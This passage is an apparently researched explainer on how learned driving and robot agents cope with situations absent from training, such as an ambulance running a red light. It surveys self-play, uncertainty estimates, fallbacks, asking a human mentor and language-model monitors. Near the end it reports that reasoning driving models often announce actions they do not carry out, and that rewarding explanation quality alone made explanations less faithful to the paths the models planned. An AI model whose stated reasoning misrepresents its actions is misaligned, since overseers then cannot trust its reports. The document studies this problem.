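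Sisask and colleagues followed the Gigaflow approach in Tartu and got much worse results. On one CARLA benchmark their two policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and practised for 630 and 57 simulated years, so scale may explain much of the difference. But some of the failures had more specific causes. In 63 test scenes, a car on a side road with a stop line should have given way to a car on the main road. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the main-road car gave way instead. Hiding the stop lines changed the behaviour in only one scene.

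The drivers had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, since their reward covered collisions but not stop lines. Giving way to an ambulance is also a convention, and drivers who don't know it have no reason to develop it through self-play. Sisask and colleagues propose training larger models for longer, and also adding rewards for specific traffic rules or learning from human drivers.

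A car trained by self-play can also drive less safely among vehicles that behave differently from it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play policies trained with a simple reward. They almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves, but did so about ten times as often among vehicles that followed a fixed set of driving rules. This higher rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training. The paper recommends Gigaflow's random reward weights because they make the copies behave differently from one another. *SPACeR* (2025), which also builds on self-play, warns that policies trained this way can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

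Practising on more varied roads does help policies handle unfamiliar traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8 per cent of tests among rule-following vehicles, compared with 3.2 per cent for those trained on 10,000 maps. With 50,000 maps the figure was 3.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. With only 100 maps, adding half an hour of recorded human driving cut the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent.

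### Generating scenes with a learned model

Engineers can also create practice with a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after a given action. An agent can practise inside these predictions, and engineers can use the model to generate events that are rare or absent in the recordings, such as an ambulance on a particular snowy street.

VISTA, an earlier simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows both the promise and the limits of building practice from recordings. Matheson (2020) describes it in *System trains driverless cars in simulation before they hit the road*. The simulator took video of a person driving down a few roads, estimated the distance to everything in the picture, and redrew the scene from positions the driver had never been in, such as half off the road. A controller practised for 10,000 simulated kilometres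 and then steered a full-size car along real streets it had not practised on. When the researchers started the car in near-crash positions, it returned to its lane within seconds, while other leading controllers failed.

This evidence comes from a real car, unlike most of the evidence from self-play. But VISTA gave the controller practice only with new views of roads, not with unpredictable drivers. Daniela Rus, one of the researchers, said they still wanted to test how the controller handled cars that jump out in front.

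*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested whether a world model could prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents. The agent practised in the model's random imagined sequences, but all its real training matches were against one opponent. It beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost by 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent with the same set-up that had also trained through self-play. The researchers had hypothesised that the imagined sequences alone would prepare the agent for new opponents, and concluded that this was wrong.

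A world model trained only on recordings of streets without ambulances has the same weakness, because it has no examples of how ambulances move. A huge collection of training videos may well include thousands of ambulances, but then the car is using knowledge from outside the trials.

### Variety of the right kind

Robot experiments have separated different kinds of variety more clearly than the driving studies. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a robot policy that had already learned many skills from a large dataset, then trained it in simulation to pick up household objects. They increased the number of training tasks from 1 to 144, and the largest set placed each of 12 objects in 12 scenes. They then tested the policy on familiar objects in new scenes, and on six objects that had appeared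 in none of the training tasks.

Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up new objects. With more tasks, the best method raised the success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects, compared with the policy before practice. That method learned action values and used them to adjust the policy. Training the robot only to imitate its own successful attempts produced much smaller gains on unseen tasks.

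Korniak and colleagues also varied scenes and objects separately. Practising with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, whereas practising with more objects improved performance on both new objects and new scenes. They suggest this is because a new scene mostly looks different, while a new object may need a different grip. The gains depended on how closely the new objects resembled those used in practice. Forks and knives became easier once the practice included spatulas, but the method that was best overall ended up far worse at handling wine bottles than when it started. The researchers call generalisation to arbitrary tasks unrealistic in practice.

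If driving works the same way, practising on a million crossings with different skies, shop fronts and road surfaces would prepare the car for new streets, but might do little to prepare it for the ambulance. For that, the practice should vary what other vehicles do and how the car has to respond, for example by including vehicles that run red lights.

### Which variations, and how often

Supporters of this view differ in how much they specify by hand. Applied Intuition's engineers wrote separate generators for roadworks, crashes and jaywalkers, while Apple's team randomised the simulated drivers' rewards, and some drivers learned to run red lights without being programmed to. Apple's approach doesn't require engineers to foresee as many particular events. But Apple's researchers still chose which parts of the reward to vary and what the drivers could observe, and those choices left out sirens.

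Engineers also have to decide how often each variation occurs, and simulating rare events too often can distort the policy. Suppose a building hides the side road and an ambulance sometimes comes through without a siren. The car can't tell these approaches from ordinary ones. It earns 10 for crossing safely, loses 1,000 in a crash, and loses 1 for stopping on green. If the simulator sends the silent ambulance once in 50 approaches, driving through earns an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the car learns to stop at every green light where the side road is hidden. If the ambulance comes once in 1,000 approaches, driving through earns about 9 on average, so the car learns to keep going.

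A car that could also edge forward slowly would have a better option than either. The engineers could generate many silent ambulances and give those episodes less weight in the updates, but to choose the weight they would need to know how often real ambulances arrive unseen and unheard.

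## The view that an agent must know the limits of its experience

Some researchers argue that training, however varied, will always leave something out. They think the car should rely on its learned values only where its training supports them, and switch to a more careful response everywhere else.

Theorists first defined this distinction precisely for agents that learn from scratch. Those agents used it to decide where to explore, which is almost the opposite of what a car needs when it meets an ambulance.

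### Counting visits

The simplest way to test what an agent knows is to count how often it has tried each action in each state. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an agent whose model of its environment has an entry for every pair of state and action, holding the reward and the chances of ending up in each possible next state. Every entry starts as unknown, and the agent assumes that trying an unknown pair will earn it the highest possible reward from then on. It then follows the plan that is best under this model. Once it has tried a pair m times, where m is a number chosen in advance, it fills in the entry with what it observed and marks it as known.

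Suppose the car uses the finer table, with separate rows for green lights with and without an ambulance, and practises in a simulator where ambulances do cross on red. In a simplified version of the method with m set to 5, both "go" and "stop" start at 10 in the ambulance row. If the car tries going first, it crashes five times before the value of "go" drops to −1,000. It then tries stopping five times, learns that stopping loses it 1 point, and from then on stops whenever there is an ambulance at a green light.

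Optimism about the unknown is useful here because it makes the agent try everything. If the table had started at −100 everywhere, the car might have stopped at its first green light, received −1 and, since −1 is better than −100, kept stopping at green lights without ever finding out that going earns 10. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that their agent avoids this trap, because whenever it follows its plan, it either earns close to the best achievable reward or has a good chance of learning about an unknown entry. The table has a finite number of entries, so the exploration ends, and the number of steps it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

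The proof sets a very high standard for "known". For a four-row table with rewards between −1,000 and 10, its formula requires more than four trillion visits to each entry to get within two points of the best average reward, even if each approach is a single decision. Anyone using the method has to settle for a much smaller m.

The guarantee also has two conditions that matter for the ambulance. First, the agent must always recognise which state it is in. An agent using the colour table can't, so it would count "green" as known even with an ambulance there. Second, Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly where the agent can get from any state to any other. A simulated crash meets this condition because the program starts a new episode, but a crash on the road doesn't.

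### An answer or "I don't know"

Counting is of little use if the agent never visits most of the rows. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a more general standard, KWIK, which also works for formulas. For each input, the learner must either make a prediction or output "I don't know", after which it observes the answer. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than a set margin. The chance of a failed run must be small, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound. These requirements must hold even if an opponent picks the inputs, so the standard doesn't depend on new situations resembling the training distribution.

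The car's formula describes each approach with three numbers: the constant, which is always 1, then "red" and "ambulance". In the simulator without ambulances, the car has met only (1, 0, 0) at green lights and (1, 1, 0) at red ones. A green light with an ambulance is (1, 0, 1). No combination of the two inputs the car has met has a 1 in the third place, so its experience doesn't limit the answer, and a KWIK learner outputs "I don't know". The ordinary formula gave 10 for the same input.

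If the rewards are not random, a learner with three features needs at most three such outputs. After one answer about an ambulance at a green light, it can work out the value for an ambulance at a red light, because (1, 1, 1) is (1, 0, 1) plus (1, 1, 0) minus (1, 0, 0).

Li and colleagues use a route-finding task to show what goes wrong without this check. An agent can choose between three routes and starts with one that costs 13. A standard fitting method, applied to the costs along that route, estimates 14 for each of the others, so the agent keeps taking the first route, even though one of the others costs 12. A KWIK learner can work out that one untried route costs 14 and that the data don't determine the cost of the other. It provisionally assumes that the unknown stretch costs nothing, tries that route and finds that it costs 12.

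Another KWIK method keeps a list of all the rules that could be true, and answers only if every rule on it gives the same answer. In the example of the two towns, both rules about sirens fit everything the car has practised. Both give the same answer for an ordinary green light, so the car can go. When a siren approaches, their answers differ, so the learner outputs "I don't know". It then observes the correct answer and removes the rule that doesn't match.

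This caution can be expensive. Suppose a crossing is safe only when certain details out of a list of twenty are all present, and the learner has to discover which ones. A learner that may guess makes at most 21 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may have to output "I don't know" on the order of a thousand times. Chance makes things worse. To estimate a single probability, Li and colleagues need this many observations:

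(1 / (2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

Here ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of failure. The car would need about 18,400 approaches to estimate how often a silent ambulance comes out of a hidden side road, to within one percentage point and with 95 per cent confidence.

The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. In the simulator where all ambulances wait at their red light, the car has met (1, 0, 1) many times and returns 10 with full confidence, even when an ambulance is driving through. A correct rule would distinguish moving ambulances from waiting ones, but no choice of the three weights can do that. Li and colleagues list the case where the true rule is outside the learner's set as an open problem.

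### Optimism and pessimism about the unknown

In a simulator, an agent corrects an optimistic assumption by acting on it and learning from the bad result. On the road, a car using the same method would give "go" a value of 10 when it first met an ambulance, because it had never tried going in that situation, and it would correct the value only after crashing.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low rewards, and nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which. No agent, however clever, can guarantee a good result without help or some further assumption.

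Pessimism means giving unknown actions a low value, such as the worst possible return. A pessimistic agent sticks to what it has tried, so it never finds out whether something else is better. Pessimism seems right for the ambulance, but it isn't enough to ensure that the car stops. With the finer table, the car has tried neither "go" nor "stop" in the row "green, ambulance", so it gives both a value of −1,000 and must again break a tie. Pessimism leads to the safe action only if the car has some reason to treat that action as known.

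An agent can also be optimistic about some actions and cautious about others. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests rules for robots that carry out plans from an AI model. Under one rule, the robot is optimistic about steps it can undo and cautious about steps it can't. Caution about irreversible steps was enough to prevent hazardous actions as long as the robot's observations were correct, and optimism about the other steps didn't make the robot less safe. These robots don't learn from rewards, but a similar rule would suit our car. It could edge forward to see past a building, since it can still stop, but would have to establish that the side road was clear before crossing. Someone would still have to specify which actions the car can undo.

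### Four models and one ambulance

A neural network has no rows to count, and the list of rules it could represent is far too long to check. As a rough substitute, engineers train an ensemble, which is several models that learn the same task from different random starting weights. The models should give similar answers where training determines the answer, but their different starting weights can lead to very different answers where it doesn't.

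Take four copies of the car's formula, all trained in the simulator without ambulances. Their ambulance weights for "go" still have their random starting values of −6, 3, −15 and 8, and those for "stop" are 7, −4, −11 and 2. The models then give these values:

| Model | "Go", ordinary green | "Go", ambulance | "Stop", ordinary green | "Stop", ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
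| B | 10 | 13 | −1 | −5 |
| C | 10 | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| D | 10 | 18 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean | 10 | 7.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 8.8 | 0 | 6.7 |

With the ambulance present, the average value for going is still well above the average for stopping, so a car that used only the ensemble's averages would go. But the standard deviation for "go", which measures how far the values typically lie from their average, rises from 0 to 8.8, a sign that the values may be unreliable. If the engineers set a threshold of 2, the car would rely on its values at the ordinary light but not when the ambulance is there.

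The threshold doesn't determine what the car should do instead. One pessimistic method is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean and take the action with the higher result. Here that gives −1.3 for going and −9.2 for stopping, so the pessimistic car drives out in front of the ambulance. With other starting weights it would have stopped, but in both cases the choice would have depended on random numbers, because the car has no more experience of stopping for an ambulance than of going in front of one. People therefore have to choose a fallback action beforehand, such as braking or calling a human, and the car has to take it whatever its learned values are.

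Averaging does help in some settings. OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, tried ensembles in two games where the agent has to avoid lava. In a simple grid world, averaging the action values of nine networks reduced deaths on levels the agent had not trained on, because a single network sometimes valued a fatal move far too highly. In CoinRun, a platform game, averaging over five agents made no significant difference. A jump there can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the group suspects the combined agent didn't act consistently from one step to the next. Disagreement between the agents did help predict when a human should step in, mainly when the agents had trained on few levels.

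How much the models disagree also depends on how the engineers set them up. If the starting weights had been a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation for "go" would have been 0.09, far below the threshold, although the car would have had just as little experience with ambulances. After practice with ambulances that all wait at red, the four models would agree on 10 even for an ambulance that doesn't wait.

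### Hoel's driving agents

Hoel (2021), in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, used ensembles for agents that drive on simulated highways and through simulated intersections. The agents make what Hoel calls tactical decisions, such as when to change lanes or whether to stop at an intersection, while other software handles the detailed steering and braking. Hoel criticized earlier learned drivers for giving no indication of how confident they are in a decision.

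His method, Ensemble Quantile Networks, estimates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however long the agent trains. Each network in the ensemble learns the range of returns an action may bring, whereas ordinary Q-learning learns only their average. A wide range indicates aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty.

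The car needs to estimate both the range of possible returns and the disagreement between its networks. In the case of the silent ambulance behind a building, every network will have learned after enough practice that going usually earns 10 but occasionally ends in a crash. Their predictions agree, so comparing them gives no warning, but the wide range of returns does. If training never included a visible ambulance and the car now meets one, each network might predict a narrow range of returns, and only the differences between the networks would show that the predictions have no basis.

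Hoel's agents use a criterion to check whether the uncertainty of each decision is acceptable. If it isn't, a backup policy can take over. In his simulations, the epistemic estimate identified situations outside the training distribution, both on highways and at intersections, and the backup policy prevented arbitrary decisions in those situations. At intersections with blocked views, the agent used the aleatoric estimate to balance risk against lost time.

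These results come only from simulation, where the experimenter chose both the training situations and the unfamiliar ones. Hoel leaves open whether a learning method can guarantee safety, and assumes that a separate safety layer always monitors the agent's decisions. The criterion also involves a compromise, because the networks rarely agree exactly. A very strict limit on disagreement would make the car brake for harmless novelties such as an unusual shadow, and a car that stops too readily can block the ambulance.

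### When the fallback fails

Braking is the obvious fallback for our car, and it works well if the car hasn't reached the line. If the car is already halfway across the intersection when the ambulance appears, braking leaves it in the way.

In *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) train a second policy to take over when the agent is uncertain. They object to the common practice of handing control to a fixed sequence of actions, which can fail because other drivers react to what the car does. In their simulation, a car turns left across oncoming traffic. Some oncoming drivers slow down for it and others don't, and the car can't directly observe which kind it is facing. The first policy learns to cross as fast as it can without a collision. The second, called the contingency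 policy, learns the same task but loses points for driving at similar speeds to the first, so it learns a different way to cross.

The contingency policy has to be able to take over wherever the first policy stops, so half of its practice episodes begin in situations that the first policy got into. During a drive, a planner simulates both policies against the kinds of driver that the car's observations haven't ruled out, and picks the policy that collides less often.

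Lecerf and colleagues report much safer driving with little loss of performance, including when other drivers behaved in ways absent from training. Both policies had been trained only with drivers who didn't slow down. But the planner allows for just two kinds of driver, aggressive and cooperative. If an ambulance driver comes up behind the car and needs it to pull over, that driver fits neither kind, and the policy with the fewest simulated collisions may still be the wrong one.

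### Asking for help

The car can also leave the decision to a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what this approach can guarantee when the agent can't undo its errors. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff of a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. A product is much stricter than an average, because a car that makes each crossing safely with a probability of 0.999 has only about a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 crossings safely.

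Plaut and colleagues first prove that the problem can't be solved in general. If the agent asks the mentor in an ever smaller share of rounds, then in some environments it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the long run, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

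The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a set that is simple enough to learn, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalisation and state it like this:

abs( μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) ) ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. The left side is how much that chance changes if the agent is in situation x but follows the mentor's advice for x′. The closer the two situations are, the smaller this change has to be.

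The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learning method that proposes actions and learns from asking the mentor at random intervals, so wrong proposals become rare. The second checks each proposal before the agent acts on it. It finds the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks for help if that situation is too different from the current one. A wrong proposal that passes this check can't add much risk, because the mentor recommended the same action in a similar situation.

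Suppose the learning method proposes "go" at the ambulance crossing. The car then measures the distance to the nearest crossing where the mentor chose "go". As with the episodic memory, the result depends on how heavily the ambulance counts in that distance. If it counts enough, the car asks the mentor, who can stop it. The algorithm doesn't need a numerical description of the situation, but it must be given distances that reflect the danger.

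Given such distances, the total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the planned number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor. In the later *Safe Learning* paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but makes their own choices from then on, so an agent that ends up in Hell gets no credit for acting as well as possible there.

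The number of questions can still be very large. In the later paper's bound, it grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and about 534,000 if n is 10. A traffic scene takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing data could improve the bounds considerably, and our car has data from its simulated practice. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Among other things, it needs perfect distances between situations, which they compare to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, and no such detector exists.

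The mentor in these proofs answers before the agent acts. If a remote operator took ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 140 metres in that time. The car therefore needs a fallback while it waits for an answer.

Experts also cost money, and the agent may not have practised with them. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem in which an agent has to decide when to hand over control to an expert it never met in training. Such an expert would help our car because they know what a siren means.

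## The view that an agent needs knowledge from outside its trials

Instead of handing control to an expert who understands sirens, other researchers want to put that knowledge into the car.

A woman on her tenth driving lesson has never driven near an ambulance, but when one comes through the crossing on her green light, she waits. She knows that ambulances carry people who may die if they arrive late, that the siren means other drivers should make way, and that an ambulance on a call may drive through a red light. She learned all this from her parents, books and television, not from rewards at traffic lights.

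The car can't learn any of this from practice that includes no sirens, as in the example of the two towns. Engineers can add ambulances to the simulator, but they need their own knowledge of ambulances to do so, so some knowledge still has to come from outside the trials. The dispute is whether engineers should supply it through the simulator, one event at a time, or give it to the agent in a more general form.

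The learner driver already has about eighteen years of experience. Her case shows that she can use what she learned elsewhere when she drives, but it doesn't prove that knowledge must come from something other than experience. Researchers have tried to give agents a similar advantage with written rules, models trained on human text and pictures, and planning.

### Written rules

Traffic law already covers much of what the car needs to know, but its rules can conflict. For example, German drivers may not cross a solid line unless something blocks their lane. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) handles such conflicts with a rulebook, a ranked list in which the car may break a lower rule to keep a higher one.

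Their rulebook has three rules. Avoiding collisions comes first, and staying in the lane and staying on the road share second place. At each step of training, the car plans a short path and receives this reward for it, on top of rewards for speed and for reaching its goal:

r = − c₁ × collision − ρ × l × ( c₂ × lane + road )

Here "collision", "lane" and "road" are each 1 if the path breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't, l is the distance driven, and c₁ and c₂ are scaling factors. In ordinary traffic ρ is 1, so every penalty counts in full. When the car approaches an object that blocks its lane, ρ drops to 0.1, which cuts the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth.

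The same device could help at our traffic light. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car while it waits at red, and local law lets drivers edge over the line to make room. The car loses 100 points for crossing the line on red and 50 for blocking an ambulance, so it stays where it is. If the ambulance activates the rulebook, the penalty for crossing the line drops to 10, and the car makes room.

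Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 scenes in the CARLA simulator, each with an object blocking the lane somewhere along an 80-metre route. Two standard learning agents that controlled steering and acceleration directly couldn't master the task, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference to them. One of the two did much better once it chose whole paths, and the rulebook then improved it further. This agent got past the obstacle most of the time, and when it failed, it had usually pulled back into its lane too early.

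This is modest evidence for the ambulance case, because all 1,000 scenes require the same exception and the simulator signalled when it applied. The rulebook affects only the reward during training, and the trained car drives without it. The car therefore learns the exception by trial and error, like everything else, so a rule about ambulances would have no effect in a simulator without ambulances.

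A program could instead check the rules while the car is driving. The rule "Give way to emergency vehicles" would then cover even the first ambulance the car meets, if the car could recognise it. But someone has to write down each exception beforehand, including the one for a police officer who waves traffic through a red light. Bogdoll and colleagues expect adding rules and scenarios to take extensive engineering effort.

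### Language models as judges of odd scenes

A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text from a vast collection of human writing. Developers call this stage pretraining because it comes before training for a particular job such as driving. The collection contains many descriptions of ambulances and of why drivers let them pass.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, used a large language model to detect scenes whose parts are all familiar but whose combination is odd. For example, Tesla cars had had trouble with switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck, and had braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars' vision was arguably correct about the truck, since it really was carrying traffic lights, but those lights weren't controlling traffic. An ambulance driving through a red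 light can also be an odd combination of familiar parts.

The monitor examines the camera image twice a second. An object detector lists what is in view and where, a program inserts the list into a prepared question, and a language model assesses whether anything in the scene might cause the car to make an error. In CARLA, the monitor flagged 92 per cent of 50 unusual scenes, while two statistical novelty detectors flagged 30 and 48 per cent. A single alarm at any point while the unusual object was in view counted as a success, a generous standard that applied to all three detectors.

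However, the monitor raised a false alarm in 46 per cent of its checks at ordinary traffic lights, where our car does all its driving. The object detector caused many of these, sometimes by reporting billboards that weren't there. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor found all 50 of the odd scenes, and its false alarm rate at ordinary traffic lights fell to 15 per cent.

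Calling a large language model for every camera frame is slow, so Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, run a fast check first. A small language model turns the description of each scene into a list of numbers, and the program compares this list with the lists for stored scenes where the robot worked reliably. This resembles the episodic memory that averages over the nearest scenes, except that the language model supplies the measure of distance. Scenes are close if their descriptions have similar meanings, so the shadow of a cloud hardly affects the distance.

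A fast check compares each scene with stored ones. If the scene is less like them than 95 per cent of ordinary scenes are, a larger language model decides whether it is dangerous and, if so, picks a fallback action from a list. In one test, a drone came across a keyboard on the ground, an object it had never seen. The fast check flagged it, and the larger model correctly let the drone land, whereas an agent that treated every novelty as a danger would have turned away.

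The drone has to keep flying while the larger model runs, so its planner keeps to paths that leave the fallbacks available, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing place the language model had chosen. A planner that did not account for the delay succeeded in 23 per cent, and one that searched for a fallback only after the alarm in 15 per cent. The simulations tested whether the drone could carry out the choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test with written descriptions of unusual flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

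### Driving models that reason in words

More recent systems use a pretrained model to drive the car. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a path for it, and some of these models first write a short explanation of what they are about to do.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA that explains its decisions in writing. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, it might write that it is stopping because two other vehicles arrived first, and then plan the next six seconds of driving. Its developers started with a network pretrained on text and images, and used recordings from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. They then trained the model on 700,000 clips with written explanations. Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards for sound explanations, for paths that matched them and for safe driving.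 The agent therefore begins its trials with a great deal of knowledge that it did not learn from rewards.

In difficult scenes, the best of the model's six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the recorded car's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without explanations. In 75 simulated scenes, the model left the road 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the other version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. NVIDIA ran these tests on its own data, and the other road users in the simulation only repeated their recorded movements.

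Independent researchers have since tested the model's successors. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Wagner, Taş and colleagues recorded 1,000 unusual scenes, such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. None of the models had trained on these scenes. The researchers scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A path that is safe but ignores an instruction to turn right gets 4 at most.

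| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | driving model that reasons in words | 5.06 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | driving model that reasons in words | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general-purpose model | 4.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general-purpose model | 4.05 |
| OneVL | driving model that reasons in words | 3.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general-purpose model | 3.57 |
| DMAD | driving model without reasoning | 3.52 |
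| UniAD | driving model without reasoning | 3.29 |
| AutoVLA | driving model that reasons in words | 3.13 |
| Epona | driving model without reasoning | 2.74 |

Nobody had trained the three general-purpose models specifically to drive, yet all of them scored higher than the driving models without reasoning. Any knowledge they have of closed lanes and accidents must come mostly from outside driving practice. Even so, a score of about 4 is far from expert driving, and the other road users in this test didn't react to the car.

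The written reasoning seems to contribute little. In 50 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the model, at least one announced action didn't match the planned path. A model might write that it will slow down and steer left around a closed lane, then plan to drive straight on at the same speed. When Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from the four driving models that use it, the scores changed by less than 0.2, and three rose slightly. The advantage of these models may therefore come from pretraining, more driving data or larger networks, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

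Wagner and colleagues also tried making the cars do what their models had stated, using a simple formula for the car's motion. This improved the scores of eight of the ten models they tested this way, but lowered the scores of the two Alpamayo models, which were already the best drivers. So for a weak driver at our crossing, the statement "I will wait for the ambulance" may be a better guide than the path the model plans.

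### Planning with known parts

An action value sums up a whole situation in one number. A model of cause and effect instead predicts what each part of a scene will do, and the car can combine these predictions in a scene it has never met.

Suppose the car has learned that it takes three seconds to clear the crossing, that vehicles keep moving unless they brake, and that two vehicles in the same place will crash. The ambulance is 30 metres away and moving at 15 metres a second, so it will arrive in two seconds, when the car would still be in its way. The car predicts a crash if it goes and none if it waits, so it waits, although it has never met an ambulance.

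Some driving models do something similar in words. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes CF-VLA, which proposes an action, works through what would follow, and corrects the action if the outcome looks unsafe.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) tested in small grid worlds whether planning helps agents outside their training tasks. One agent plans before each move but can consider only a few objects at a time. It selects those that matter for what it currently intends to do, as a driver turning left watches the oncoming traffic and ignores the shop fronts. A second agent, Skipper, also divides a long task into shorter ones and plans their order. Zhao reports that selecting relevant objects significantly improved performance on tasks outside the training set, and that Skipper coped better when conditions differed from training.

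Many planning agents generate their own intermediate targets, and some of these are impossible to reach. Our car, for example, might aim to reach the far side of the crossing before the ambulance arrives, even though the car is too slow. Zhao also found that most of the agents pursued unreachable targets as readily as reachable ones. Zhao added a component that learns to estimate whether a target is reachable and rejects it if not, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

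Recombination works if the parts behave in the new scene as they did in the old ones. In a grid world with a new layout, the walls have moved but they still block the way. At our crossing, one of the parts behaves differently. Every vehicle that approached a red light in the simulator braked for it, so a car that learned this well will predict that the ambulance will brake too, and will go. To predict correctly, it needs to know what ambulance drivers do, which it didn't know at the start.

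### Time to think

A model that reasons before it acts may respond too late. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4, queried over an internet connection, took almost 19 seconds on average to reason about a scene. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 260 metres in that time.

That figure is now out of date for short answers. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* takes 99 milliseconds to get from camera image to path, including 70 for the explanation, and the car moves about 1.4 metres in that time. But the explanation is only 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At the same rate, a more thorough explanation of 1,000 tokens would take 1.75 seconds, and the car would travel about 24 metres.

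Slowing down early can give an agent time to reason longer, as it did for the drone. But the simulated drone had to wait at most 1.5 seconds for an answer, while on the real drone even the faster of two large models took 3.1 seconds on average. A car could also slow down early if it sees the ambulance from far away, but not if the ambulance comes out from behind a building.

### Confident mistakes

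A language model can also give a fluent, reasonable answer based on a wrong description of the scene. If the object detector reports a white van instead of an ambulance, the model's advice will suit a white van. Elhafsi and colleagues found that their language-model monitor caught only 9 per cent of the object detector's errors. One of the statistical detectors caught 80 per cent, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half of the cases without an error. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of monitor, since the two fail in different cases.

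Training can make the explanations more convincing without making the driving match them. When NVIDIA's researchers rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a scale up to 1. When they also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85 and the grade did not fall. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem if they measure it. However, the later Alpamayo models did everything they announced in only about 15 per cent of Wagner's scenes.

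General knowledge also leaves out facts about the particular vehicle, such as how quickly it can brake on a wet road. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that a language model monitoring a robot needs information about that robot's strengths and limits.

### Does pretraining only move the edge?

Critics can argue that pretraining only extends the range of things an agent has met. An ambulance is new to our car but common in the training data of a network trained on the internet, so a correct answer about ambulances is no evidence that the network can handle something it has never met.

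Some of the driving research backs those who recommend varied training. *nuReasoning* (2026) finds that current vision-language-action models are still brittle in rare scenes, and attributes this to training collections that consist mostly of routine driving. As a remedy, it offers 20,000 clips of rare situations, about 111 hours in total. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) similarly argues that the benefit of pretrained models in rare scenes depends largely on how developers organise the training data. Both remedies amount to more practice with unusual scenes.

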